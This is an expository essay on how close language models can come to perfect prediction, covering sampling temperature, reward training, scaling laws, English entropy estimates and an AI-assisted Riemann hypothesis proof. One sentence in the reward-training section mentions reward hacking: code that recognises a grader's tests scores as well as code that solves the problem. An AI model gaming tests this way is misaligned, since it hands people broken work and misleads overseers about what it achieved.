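With unlimited computation, a perfect predictor could find a proof by checking every possible proof in order of length. But it has to give each continuation its true probability, and most documents that announce a proof like this don't contain a valid one. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that claimed proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong. Suppose that of every 1,000 documents that announce a proof, 600 come from mistaken amateurs, 399 are fiction or jokes, and one is genuine. The perfect predictor would then write a valid proof in one of every 1,000 samples on average. The rest would be flawed proofs with the kinds of mistakes that amateurs and novelists make. A more emphatic prompt could make a valid proof even less likely if people with real proofs tend to be less emphatic.

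Someone who drew about 4,600 samples would have a 99% chance of getting at least one valid proof, and a reliable proof checker would find it.

Another approach is to choose a context that rarely contains errors. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, and Mathlib is its community library of mathematics. A perfect predictor that continues a theorem in a Mathlib file would almost always write a valid proof, because the library accepts only valid proofs. But this doesn't help with open problems. Mathlib contains a precise statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but as long as nobody has a proof, the most likely text to follow it is other mathematics.

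### Sampling only the likeliest output

People can also change how a program draws tokens from the model's probabilities, without changing the prompt. A setting called the temperature, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the true probabilities in the kettle example go from 70%, 20% and 10% to about 91%, 7% and 2%. Near zero, the program almost always picks the most likely token.

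*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows how sampling at a low temperature can make a model better than everyone it learned from. Suppose three chess players each blunder in a different third of all positions and otherwise find the best move. In every position, two of the three find the best move, so a model that predicts them perfectly, without knowing which of them is playing, gives that move a probability of 2/3. Ordinary sampling therefore does no better than the players, who are each right two thirds of the time. But the best move is always the most likely one, so sampling at a temperature near zero works like a majority vote, and the model never blunders.

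Zhang and colleagues also prove that ordinary sampling can't beat the best player in their setting, because the model's average result is the average of the players' results. The proof assumes that every player is equally likely to have made any given move. They leave open whether a model that gives more weight to the better players could beat the best one without a low temperature.

The experiment used transformers with 50 million parameters, trained on games from a collection of about a billion on the website Lichess. Each model's training games came only from players rated up to a set maximum, which was 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training text contained the moves and the result, with no board, rules or ratings. The models then played 300 games each against Stockfish at three of its weaker settings, and lost a game if they failed to produce a legal move in five attempts in a row.

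At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. At a temperature of 1, they did not surpass the players they were trained on. The gain came mainly from a few positions where a weak player might make a serious mistake. In games played by the model trained on players rated up to 1000, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, and the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%.

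The third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not become better than its sources. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training games were less varied, because they found that players in this larger group chose more similar moves in common positions. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes. But a 1500 player also lacks some of the ideas a 2000 player has, and a vote can't supply ideas that none of the voters have.

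A vote also makes shared errors more common. If 70% of documents repeat a health myth, a temperature near zero raises its frequency from 70% to nearly 100%. Zhang and colleagues stress that their experiment shows only that errors can be removed, not that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish removing errors from two other effects: selecting the right source for each question, and generalising to skills that no single source has. They study all three with simulated experts who each know part of a network of facts, and find that several kinds of diversity in the data help.

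Low-temperature sampling already departs from the prediction minimum, since it leaves almost nothing for the less common continuations that people often choose.

### Writing out the steps

When an answer takes more steps than a real transformer performs for each token, letting the model write down intermediate results can help, but a better prompt or a lower temperature can't. For example, to find the thousandth row of the automaton rule 30 without writing out the earlier rows, a network would have to apply the rule 1,000 times in succession. If it writes out each row, it only has to apply the rule once per row, because it can read the previous row from the context.

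However, errors add up. A model that gets each row right 99.9% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting all of the first 1,000 rows right, unless it can notice and correct its errors.

A perfect predictor doesn't need the extra computation that comes from writing out its reasoning, but it may still answer better after careful reasoning, because careful authors are more often right. Base models also imitate how people present their reasoning. Published arguments usually leave out the dead ends and repeated checks that led to them, so a good predictor may rarely write the most useful steps.

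### From demonstrations to rewards

Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller set of examples. If the examples are good answers by experts, the loss has the same formula as before but a different minimum, and a model at that minimum answers as the experts do. nostalgebraist compares this to putting food at the end of a maze to find out whether a mouse can solve it. Fine-tuning directly trains the model to use particular abilities it has. It seems to do this largely by strengthening patterns the model already has, since adjusting only the bias terms, a small fraction of its parameters, can bring the same benefits as adjusting all of them.

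Reward training changes the formula as well. The model produces an answer, a grader scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, without needing an example of a good answer. If nothing else constrains the model, the optimum is to put all probability on the highest-scoring answers, however rarely people would write them. Suppose a grader rewards "coffee" in the kettle example, and training raises the model's probability for it to 99%, leaving 0.5% each for tea and soup. The model's loss on real stories would then be 6.1 bits, compared with a minimum of 1.16.

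Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the base model. The model then maximises

average score − β × (Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new model from the base model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The optimum has a simple form. Each answer's new probability is proportional to

(probability under the base model) × e^(score/β)

If right answers score 1, wrong ones score 0 and β is 0.1, every right answer gains a factor of about 22,000 before rescaling. The result depends heavily on the starting point:

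| Chance of a right answer from the base model | Chance at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.6% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.2% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.002% |

A weaker penalty would bring all three close to 100%, but training might never reach that level. The grader can only reward answers the model produces, and a model that succeeds once in a million attempts will need a million attempts on average to get its first reward. A better predictor is therefore a better starting point for reward training, even though that training then moves it away from the minimum of the prediction loss.

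When a model is trained on rewards, the grader becomes the new limit on its abilities. A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* argued that a model trained on feedback could become much stronger than people, but only as far as the intelligence of the feedback process allowed. This is plausible when the feedback consists of people's opinions, because people can't reward a difference that they don't notice. But a grader doesn't always need to be as able as the model. Multiplying two primes is enough to check a factorisation, and a simple program can check a proof that no person could have found. A weak grader can also reward the wrong behaviour. If a program only has to pass a few tests, code that recognises the tests scores as well as code that solves the problem. A fixed set of tasks also sets a limit, because it provides no further signal once the model gets full marks.

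### New abilities or old ones?

Researchers disagree about how much reward training adds to what the base model could already do. A common test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) used it to compare base models with reward-trained versions across several model families, sizes and training algorithms. It found that all the reward-trained models' lines of reasoning were already present in the base models. Training also made some problems harder to solve, because it removed a correct line of reasoning that the base model sometimes found.

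An invented example with two problems shows how a model can improve and lose range at the same time:

| | Base model | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 2% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 2% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 99% | 50% |

Someone who uses the model once per problem would much prefer the version trained on rewards, but someone who can check 256 answers per problem would prefer the base model.

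*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that a different procedure does extend the range. The procedure uses repeated sampling to find problems at or beyond the edge of the base model's ability, provides guidance from a teacher on them, and then uses reward training to consolidate what the model has learned. Both pass@1 and pass@256 improved for base models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. This shows that training of this kind can go beyond the base model. But the new patterns came from the teacher, so the result is weaker evidence about what rewards can do by themselves.

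Whether an ability is "already present" in a base model also depends on how many attempts are allowed. The model gives every possible text some probability, so in a sense every proof is already present. In practice, a proof counts as present if it turns up within a few hundred attempts. Consider a proof of 10,000 tokens for which the base model gives each correct token a probability of 99%. It would complete the proof less than once in 10^43 attempts. If reward training raises the probability of each token to 99.99%, the model succeeds 37% of the time. So on long tasks, reward training can in effect create a new ability by making the model more reliable at steps it could already do.

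Reward training has scaling curves too, though they are newer than those for prediction and describe scores instead of the loss. In 2025 Khatri, Madaan and colleagues published *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, based on more than 400,000 hours of computation on graphics processors. They fitted the share of problems solved, R, with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

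Here C is the computation spent, R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With a starting score of 20%, a ceiling of 60% and B = 1, the score would be 40% at C_mid, 56% at ten times C_mid and 59.6% at a hundred times C_mid. In a run of 100,000 hours, a curve fitted to the first part closely predicted the rest. Some changes to the training method raised the ceiling, while others mainly affected how quickly the model approached it. So A is a limit for one model, method and set of problems, much as the constant E in a prediction scaling law is a limit for one architecture and dataset.

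### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis. The events leading to the proof began with a failed attempt, which Anthropic described that August in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). A member of staff had asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the problem. Claude did not find a proof, but it showed that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the critical line, up from the 41.6% mathematicians had already established. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof.

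On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, which *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) estimates is probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written programs had checked the proof itself.

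Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge thought of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting, and found the right situation to try it in. Then, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The argument is based on Stepanov's method, which settles an analogous problem by using polynomials that vanish many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this, so Claude suggested imitating it with a long chain of operations called theta lifts. The chain's length grows with the square root of the length of the sum over primes they were studying. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* observes that the result, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the AI.

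Few people had expected a proof so soon. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof around 2050. Mowshowitz describes an exchange in which someone asked Claude for the chance of such an effort succeeding within 40 days, and it answered 0.05%. It later identified its biggest mistake as failing to consider that the person might be asking because the proof already existed. A perfect predictor would have used that clue. It could also factor the 2,048-bit products that still seem to be beyond every known method. The model behind the proof was therefore far from a perfect predictor in general, but it still helped to solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years.

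It also produced its proof very differently from a model that continues a prompt about a verified proof. An expert chose the direction, and the model wrote Lean code that would come to 170 million tokens at ten tokens a line, with each token taking another pass through the network. According to Maier, Alpöge and Claude also drafted a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge chose not to publish. Two days after the announcement, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole proof.

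One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that the Lean code, which provided the formal check, was the only reason to take it seriously. Even a genuine proof can look like the work of a crank, so a prompt that merely announces a proof gives a predictor little evidence of whether the proof is genuine.

It is hard to say how much of this ability came from reward training, because the public accounts of the proof focus on the mathematics and the checking. They give no basis for dividing the credit among prediction training, reward training, Alpöge's guidance and the computation used in the search.

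Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods to generalise to "anything you can definitely test", including the improvement of AI itself. Williams thinks the skill may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and imagines models that solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be right, because no program can check a wedding plan the way Lean checks a proof.

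## How low is the minimum for human text?

Estimates of the entropy of English range from about 0.4 to 1.3 bits per character. They differ partly because they use different texts, and poems are harder to predict than web pages, and partly because they use different methods. A predictor's loss gives an upper bound on the entropy, but every claim about how far the entropy is below that bound depends on an assumption or an extrapolation.

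### Guessing letters

*Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (Shannon, 1951) uses an alphabet of 27 symbols, the letters and the space. If all were equally likely, each would carry 4.75 bits. From frequency tables, Shannon calculated 4.03 bits per symbol for a predictor that uses only the frequency of each symbol, 3.32 for one that also uses the previous symbol, and 3.1 for one that uses the previous two. He had no tables for longer sequences, so he used people as the predictors instead.

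Shannon asked a subject who knew the text so far to guess the next letter until they got it right, and he recorded how many guesses each letter took. In one passage of 102 symbols, the subject guessed 79 correctly on the first try. An identical twin who guessed in the same way could recover the text from the guess counts, so the text and the counts have the same entropy.

Suppose that a subject's first guess is right 80% of the time and the second guess is right in all other cases. Two very different kinds of text would produce this result:

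- In every context, the likelier letter has a probability of 80%. The entropy is then 0.72 bits.
- In 60% of contexts the next letter is certain, and in the other 40% it is a toss-up between two letters. The first guess is again right 80% of the time, but the entropy is only 0.4 bits.

These are the extremes, so the entropy lies between 0.4 and 0.72 bits. In general, if q_i is the share of letters that take i guesses,

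Σ i × (q_i − q_(i+1)) × log₂ i ≤ entropy ≤ −Σ q_i × log₂ q_i

The upper bound holds no matter how badly the subject guesses. The proof of the lower bound assumes that the subject always names the letters in order of their true probability, which no person does. Bad guesses can push the lower figure above the true entropy. Shannon thought, from rough calculations, that the formula's result for ideal guesses was far enough below the true entropy to make up for this.

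Shannon took his passages from a biography, Dumas Malone's *Jefferson the Virginian*. When the subject knew the preceding 100 letters, their first guess at the next one was right 80 times out of 100, and the lower and upper bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. The samples were small, and the upper bound rises from 1.8 bits with seven known letters to 2.3 with eleven, even though knowing more letters can't make the next one less predictable on average. Shannon also observed that people generally did somewhat worse on newspapers, scientific writing and poetry.

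Mahoney's *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* tried to narrow the range by simulating Shannon's guessing game with language models of known entropy and checking where that entropy fell between the two bounds. The results suggested that the entropy of English is 1.1 bits per character or less.

### Betting on letters

The number of guesses leaves out how confident the subject was. Someone who is 99% sure of a letter and someone who is 51% sure make the same first guess. Cover and King (1978), in *A convergent gambling estimate of the entropy of English*, therefore had people bet. Before each letter, a subject divides their capital among the 27 symbols. The stake on the correct symbol pays 27 for 1, and the subject loses the rest. If the capital grows from 1 to S_n after n letters, the estimate is

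log₂ 27 − (1/n) × log₂ S_n

A subject who always spreads the money evenly ends with the capital they started with, and the formula gives 4.75 bits. One who always bets half the money on the correct letter multiplies their capital by 13.5 each time, which gives 1 bit. The formula is equivalent to averaging −log₂ of the share bet on the correct letter, which is the training loss with a person in place of the network.

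If the subject knows the true probabilities and bets accordingly, the estimate converges to the entropy. Otherwise, it is an upper bound on the entropy in the long run. Cover and King's preliminary result was about 1.3 bits per character. A lecture by Tune (2013) in *Information Theory* gives 1.34 bits per character for *Jefferson the Virginian*.

### Why there is an upper bound but no lower one

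On average, no predictor's loss on new text can be below the text's entropy, so better language models lower the upper bound on that entropy. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) reports losses of 0.55 bits per byte for DeepSeek V3 and 0.54 for the largest version of Llama 3.1, on excerpts from a text collection called the Pile. Most characters in English text take up one byte, so these figures are close to bits per character. But the Pile has been public since 2020, and a model that had memorised some of the excerpts could have a loss below their entropy.

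Fiction is less predictable. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) measured 2.56 nats per token on 925 Reddit stories, using a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The paper assumes three to four characters per token, so this is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character.

A lower bound must hold for every possible predictor, including ones nobody has thought of. A sample of text can't establish such a bound, because data that looks random may still follow a rule, as the output of a pseudorandom number generator does. Human writing might likewise contain regularities that no current model has found.

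Agreement between models doesn't show how close they are to the minimum either. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) compares the loss of several models' combined predictions with the models' average loss. The combined predictions have a lower loss wherever the models disagree, and at least that much of the average loss is therefore reducible. But combining models doesn't remove a mistake they all make, so models that agree perfectly could be at the entropy or far above it.

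### The constant in a scaling law

The constant E in a scaling law is an estimate of the minimum loss, and it is lower than any measured loss. In the Chinchilla study, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69 nats per token, using more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) repeated the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They didn't have the data, so they reconstructed 240 training runs from a plot in the original paper, reading each loss from the colour of a point. With the same formula, they obtained a minimum of 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. Hoffmann and colleagues later confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up.

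At 4.8 characters per token, 1.69 nats per token is about 0.51 bits per character, and 1.82 is about 0.55. The conversion is rough because the 4.8 figure comes from a different vocabulary and dataset.

The plot's colour scale starts at 2.00, so both values are well below the losses in the data. For a model with 16 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens, the original formula predicts a loss of 2.02 and the corrected one predicts 2.06. This difference of 0.04 grows to 0.12 in the limit, so a small error in the fit can become a much larger error in the estimated minimum.

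The choice of formula can matter even more. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to the same experiments on program code. The Chinchilla formula gave a substantial floor, and the newer Farseer formula gave one near zero. The paper argues that a floor near zero may be more realistic because most long passages occur only once in a collection. But this lowers only the training-set minimum and isn't evidence of how predictable new code is. The disagreement between the fits is more informative than the paper's argument for the lower floor.

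A fitted constant can also appear where the true floor is zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes networks trained to reproduce their own input. A large enough network can do this perfectly, so the researchers expected no irreducible loss, but the formula fitted substantially worse without a constant term. They suspect that some of the input has so little structure that the networks learn it extremely slowly. On pure random noise, the loss fell with an exponent of only 0.04, so making the network ten times larger reduces the loss by about 9%. Over the range of sizes that is practical to test, a loss that falls this slowly is hard to tell from a constant. The Chinchilla constant could similarly include patterns in language that much larger models would learn, or that a different kind of model would learn quickly.

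### Longer contexts and different genres

The minimum also depends on how much text the predictor is given. Shannon took his results to mean that the entropy stops falling after about 100 letters. Scheibner and colleagues tested this on contexts of up to about 10,000 characters, with three published models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and a smaller-scale one they trained themselves. On web pages from the C4 collection, the loss of all four models was still falling slowly at the longest contexts they could handle. The loss was also still falling on Wikipedia, and seemed to level off only on poetry.

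As the context got longer, the models could predict more of the tokens with near certainty, which accounted for about half of the decline. The rest came from gradual improvement on the other tokens.

Scheibner and colleagues also looked for long-range structure without a model, by counting how often each pair of characters occurs at a given distance. In C4, characters thousands of positions apart are still slightly correlated. This supports the main result but doesn't prove it, because a correlation can be passed along through the text in between. The distant text would then add nothing for a reader who has seen the rest.

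Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, point out that these models were trained on other text, so their losses need not converge to the entropy of the test collections. The researchers trained and tested their own models on the same collections. They describe the entropy as a limit plus a part that shrinks as n^−γ, where n is the number of tokens in the context. They found γ to be about 0.27 for Wikipedia articles and 0.33 for simple stories written by AI models, so doubling the context removes 17% of the part above the limit for the articles and 20% for the stories. Several types of network gave similar values, which suggests that the decline is a property of the text. However, the data only supports this rate of decline for contexts of a few dozen tokens.

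De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, estimated where the curves measured by Scheibner and colleagues would end. In his theory, each document has its own variant of the grammar, and a reader learns about it whenever the text uses a rule for the first time. New rules become rarer as the document goes on, so each further token of context helps less. The fitted limits are:

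| Text | Model | Limit in bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | OLMo 2 | 0.69 |
| Web pages (C4) | Llama 3.2 | 0.71 |
| Web pages (C4) | OLMo 2 | 0.72 |
| Web pages (C4) | Qwen3 | 0.76 |
| Web pages (C4) | DCLM, trained by Scheibner and colleagues | 0.84 |
| Poetry | OLMo 2 | 1.20 |

These values are converted from De Giuli's figures in nats per token because his column in bits seems to list three of the models in the wrong order.

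The four limits for web pages differ even though the text is the same, which shows that such a constant depends on the model. The text has only one entropy, so if the fits are right, at least 0.13 of DCLM's 0.84 bits must come from the model's own shortcomings. The fits are approximate, because De Giuli read the data off published graphs by hand and adjusted some of the curves manually. For Llama and Qwen, the measured loss was still falling where the fitted curve had begun to level off, so their limits may be too high.

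### Comparing the recent estimates

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use a much lower floor, with a main value of 0.46 bits per byte, for web pages collected in August 2026, which most models can't have seen in training. They repeat their analysis for floors from 0.38 to 0.48. This contradicts De Giuli's 0.71 less than it seems to, because his figure is the limit for small, fixed models as the context grows without end. A scaling law like Chinchilla's instead gives the limit as the model and its training data grow but the context doesn't. A perfect predictor isn't restricted in model size, training data or context, so the entropy of the same text should be no higher than either limit.

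*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) makes its estimate without a language model. It reduces the text of Project Gutenberg books to an alphabet of 27 symbols, counts what follows each sequence of letters, and merges sequences with similar continuations. This gives 0.77 bits per character for human prose and 0.74 for long texts by GPT-5. Estimates based on counts tend to be too low, because a sequence that occurs only a few times shows only a few of its possible continuations. The method leaves out the rarest sequences, but this may not remove the whole error, so 0.77 is not a reliable upper or lower bound.

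Most of this evidence fits a minimum of about 0.4 to 0.7 bits per character for ordinary web text, with the upper end better supported. Fiction and poetry have higher minimums, so the minimum for a training run also depends on its mix of texts.

### Could the entropy fall to zero?

In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg reexamined Shannon's data and argued that it showed no plateau. He proposed that the entropy of the next character falls in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of characters before it. If this continued forever, the entropy per character would approach zero, and a text 100 times as long would contain only 10 times as much information.

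If the entropy were 1 bit after 100 characters, Hilberg's formula would give 0.1 bits after 10,000 characters and 0.01 after a million. The models' losses fall much more slowly, and at 10,000 characters they are still several times higher than 0.1 bits. The losses are only upper bounds on the entropy, so they don't refute Hilberg's formula. Scheibner and colleagues consider their results consistent with an entropy that eventually falls to zero, though more slowly than the earlier data suggested.

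A simple argument against the conjecture is that writers keep making free choices. If an author chooses between two equally suitable words once every 100 characters, and nothing earlier in the text helps predict the choice, the entropy can't fall below 0.01 bits per character. It could reach zero only if such choices became ever rarer or ever more predictable as the text went on, which seems unlikely for human authors. But the argument rules out only a minimum of exactly zero, and the minimum could still be far below any current estimate.

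Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, describes the question as open. The study counts how often sequences of each length recur in novels, and uses the counts to estimate how the information in a passage grows with its length. In one novel of almost 600,000 characters, some sequences of nearly 60 characters occur more than once. Growth as a power of the logarithm of the length often fitted as well as a power law or better. In the long run, such growth is slower than Hilberg's square root. But Tanaka-Ishii left out a term for growth in proportion to length, where a positive entropy per character would appear, because it can't be separated reliably from the rest at these lengths. The measures also give more weight to common sequences than Shannon's entropy does.

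If Hilberg is right, the minimum keeps falling toward zero as the context gets longer. The training loss would still have a positive minimum, because documents end and the loss includes their beginnings, which are harder to predict. Under Hilberg's formula, the average entropy per character over a long document is twice the entropy at its last character. Even if the entropy levels off, the evidence from web pages and Wikipedia suggests that it does so beyond 10,000 characters. A model with a longer context could therefore have a loss below the constant that researchers fitted to models with shorter contexts.

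## How close does present training come to the minimum?

According to the best-known scaling law, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model of 2024, ends its training about 0.13 nats per token above the minimum loss. The minimum makes up 93% of the model's loss, but halving the remaining gap would take roughly 90 times as much computation. These figures extrapolate from a formula that researchers fitted to much smaller models in 2022, and newer fits give different estimates of the computation needed.

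### The distance for two models

The formula is the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted to their own training runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is meant to be the loss of an ideal predictor of the same text, though its value is uncertain by at least 0.1. The second term is the extra loss of a network that has only N parameters, even if its training is perfect. The third is the extra loss from stopping after D tokens, when the network has seen only a sample of the text and made a limited number of adjustments.

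Hoffmann and colleagues tested their results by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size term is 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34, or 0.083, and its data term is 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28, or 0.163.

| Model | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Reducible loss | Floor as a share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.25 | 87% |
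| A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B | 15.6 trillion | 0.046 | 0.083 | 0.13 | 93% |

Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust it takes four more operations. That makes 5.9 × 10^23 operations for Chinchilla and 3.8 × 10^25 for the larger model. Using 65 times the computation therefore roughly halved the distance to the minimum.

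The second row gives the predicted loss for a Chinchilla-style model at Llama's scale. Llama's measured loss is not comparable because Llama has a different vocabulary and different training text. The largest model in the fit had about 16 billion parameters, one twenty-fifth as many as Llama.

### What each halving costs

To halve the size term, N has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7. To halve the data term, D has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.28), or 11.9. Computation grows with the product of the two, so halving the whole reducible loss takes about 91 times as much. The same factor applies to every later halving:

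| Halvings beyond the Llama-sized model | Reducible loss | Floor as a share of the loss | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.129 | 93% | 16 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| 1 | 0.065 | 96% | 190 trillion | 3.5 × 10^27 |
| 2 | 0.032 | 98% | 2,200 trillion | 3.2 × 10^29 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 99% | 26,000 trillion | 2.9 × 10^31 |

Going from 93% to 99% would therefore take some 760,000 times the computation, even though the model is already close to the minimum in nats. It would never reach the minimum, because the formula implies that reaching E takes infinite computation, as Barnett and Besiroglu point out.

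The percentage is also a poor measure of progress, because it depends on how much noise the text contains. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) suggests imagining random tokens added to the training text. This raises every model's loss by the same amount, so only the distance from the new minimum is informative. Suppose that a tenth of all tokens were random draws from a vocabulary of 100,000. Each would have a loss of 11.5 nats, and the Llama-sized model would be at 96% instead of 93%, although its predictions would be no better.

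The exponents of 0.34 and 0.28 could change. Hoffmann and colleagues mention theoretical reasons to expect values nearer to 0.5 in simple cases, and they urge researchers to find training methods that raise them. If both were 0.5, halving the gap to the minimum loss would take only 16 times as much computation.

### Later fits and published losses

If the reducible loss falls in proportion to C^−p, where C is the computation, halving it requires 2^(1/p) times as much computation. This factor can be used to compare fits that use different text and vocabularies.

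The corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues has a higher floor and a larger data exponent, 0.37. It puts the Llama-sized model only about 0.08 above the floor. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) fits a curve with a floor to much smaller training runs and finds p to be about 0.1. *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a p of 0.091 for a family of models with up to 7 billion parameters. It also quotes Microsoft's fit for a far larger model, MAI-Base-2 (Microsoft AI, 2026).

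| Fit | p | Computation needed for a halving |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.154 | 91 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.178 | 49 times |
| Porian and colleagues | about 0.1 | about 1,000 times |
| Bu and colleagues, own models | 0.091 | about 2,000 times |
| Microsoft AI, MAI-Base-2 | 0.177 | 50 times |

The fits differ so much partly because the floor and the exponent are hard to estimate separately. Over the range that researchers can test, a curve that drops quickly towards a high floor looks much like one that drops slowly towards a low floor. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), leaving the floor out of a fit to six Pythia models changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two. A claim about what a halving requires is therefore only as reliable as its estimate of the floor, E.

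Microsoft's fit is the most relevant to current models. MAI-Base-2 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which it uses 80 billion for any one token, and it trained on 50 trillion tokens, counting repeats. The fitted curve is

L(C) = 0.696 + 0.428 × (C/10^22)^−0.177

With about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, this gives a loss of 0.80, of which 0.11 is reducible. The floor of 0.696 can't be compared with Hoffmann and colleagues' 1.69, because Microsoft measured the loss on its own mixture of text. But the reducible loss is similar to the 0.13 for the Llama-sized model, which used somewhat more computation.

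The total loss is easier to predict than its distance from the minimum. Bu and colleagues used Microsoft's curve, the smaller models in the same family and the first three of MAI-Base-2's 95 checkpoints to forecast the rest of its training. Their forecast of the final loss was within 0.3% of the actual value. An error of 0.3% would be about 2% of the reducible loss if the estimated floor is right, but the forecast doesn't test that estimate.

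Predictions further out are less reliable. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a new formula and compares it with the Chinchilla formula on several sets of training runs. On one set, the new formula's errors were about a third the size of the Chinchilla formula's for models larger than those used in the fit. For the runs furthest from the fit, the two formulas had almost equally large errors. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found that scaling-law estimates are hard to reproduce and that estimates from small models are unreliable.

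Better training methods also bring the loss closer to the minimum without more computation. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) compares the AI company's models with leading open ones on text that none of them had seen. On research papers, DeepSeek V4 Pro had a loss of 0.404 bits per byte, and Magic's model reached 0.407 with about a fiftieth of the computation. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a fiftyfold saving is equivalent to cutting the distance to the minimum by a little less than half. Magic's models also showed diminishing returns. The tenfold increase in computation that brought the loss on these papers to 0.407 had lowered it by 0.056 bits per byte, but the next tenfold increase lowered it by only 0.024, to 0.383.

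Outsiders can't make such measurements for Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's GPT models, because the developers don't release the base models. OpenAI published its own loss curve in November 2026. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) gives the values as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that all leading developers report this measure. Microsoft was the first to respond, reporting 0.819 for its model on OpenAI's test text. Anthropic and Google had not published comparable figures by then. Even with OpenAI's figures, we can't calculate how far the models are from the minimum, because the entropy of the test text is unknown.

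### What could stop the curve earlier

The formula sets no limit on how much text developers can find. In 2024, researchers at Epoch estimated the usable stock of public human writing at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after allowing for good text to be used more than once. MAI-Base-2's 50 trillion tokens are a sixth of the central estimate. One more halving from the Llama-sized model would take 190 trillion tokens, which may be barely possible, but a second would take 2,200 trillion, more than twice the top of the range.

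Under the 2022 formula, with D fixed at 300 trillion, the data term keeps the loss 0.036 nats per token above the minimum, even for an infinitely large model trained on all that text.

Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives a stricter formula than Chinchilla's, in which the reducible loss depends only on whichever is scarcer, parameters or training text. If text is scarcer, adding parameters does not reduce the loss, whereas in the Chinchilla formula it always reduces it a little.

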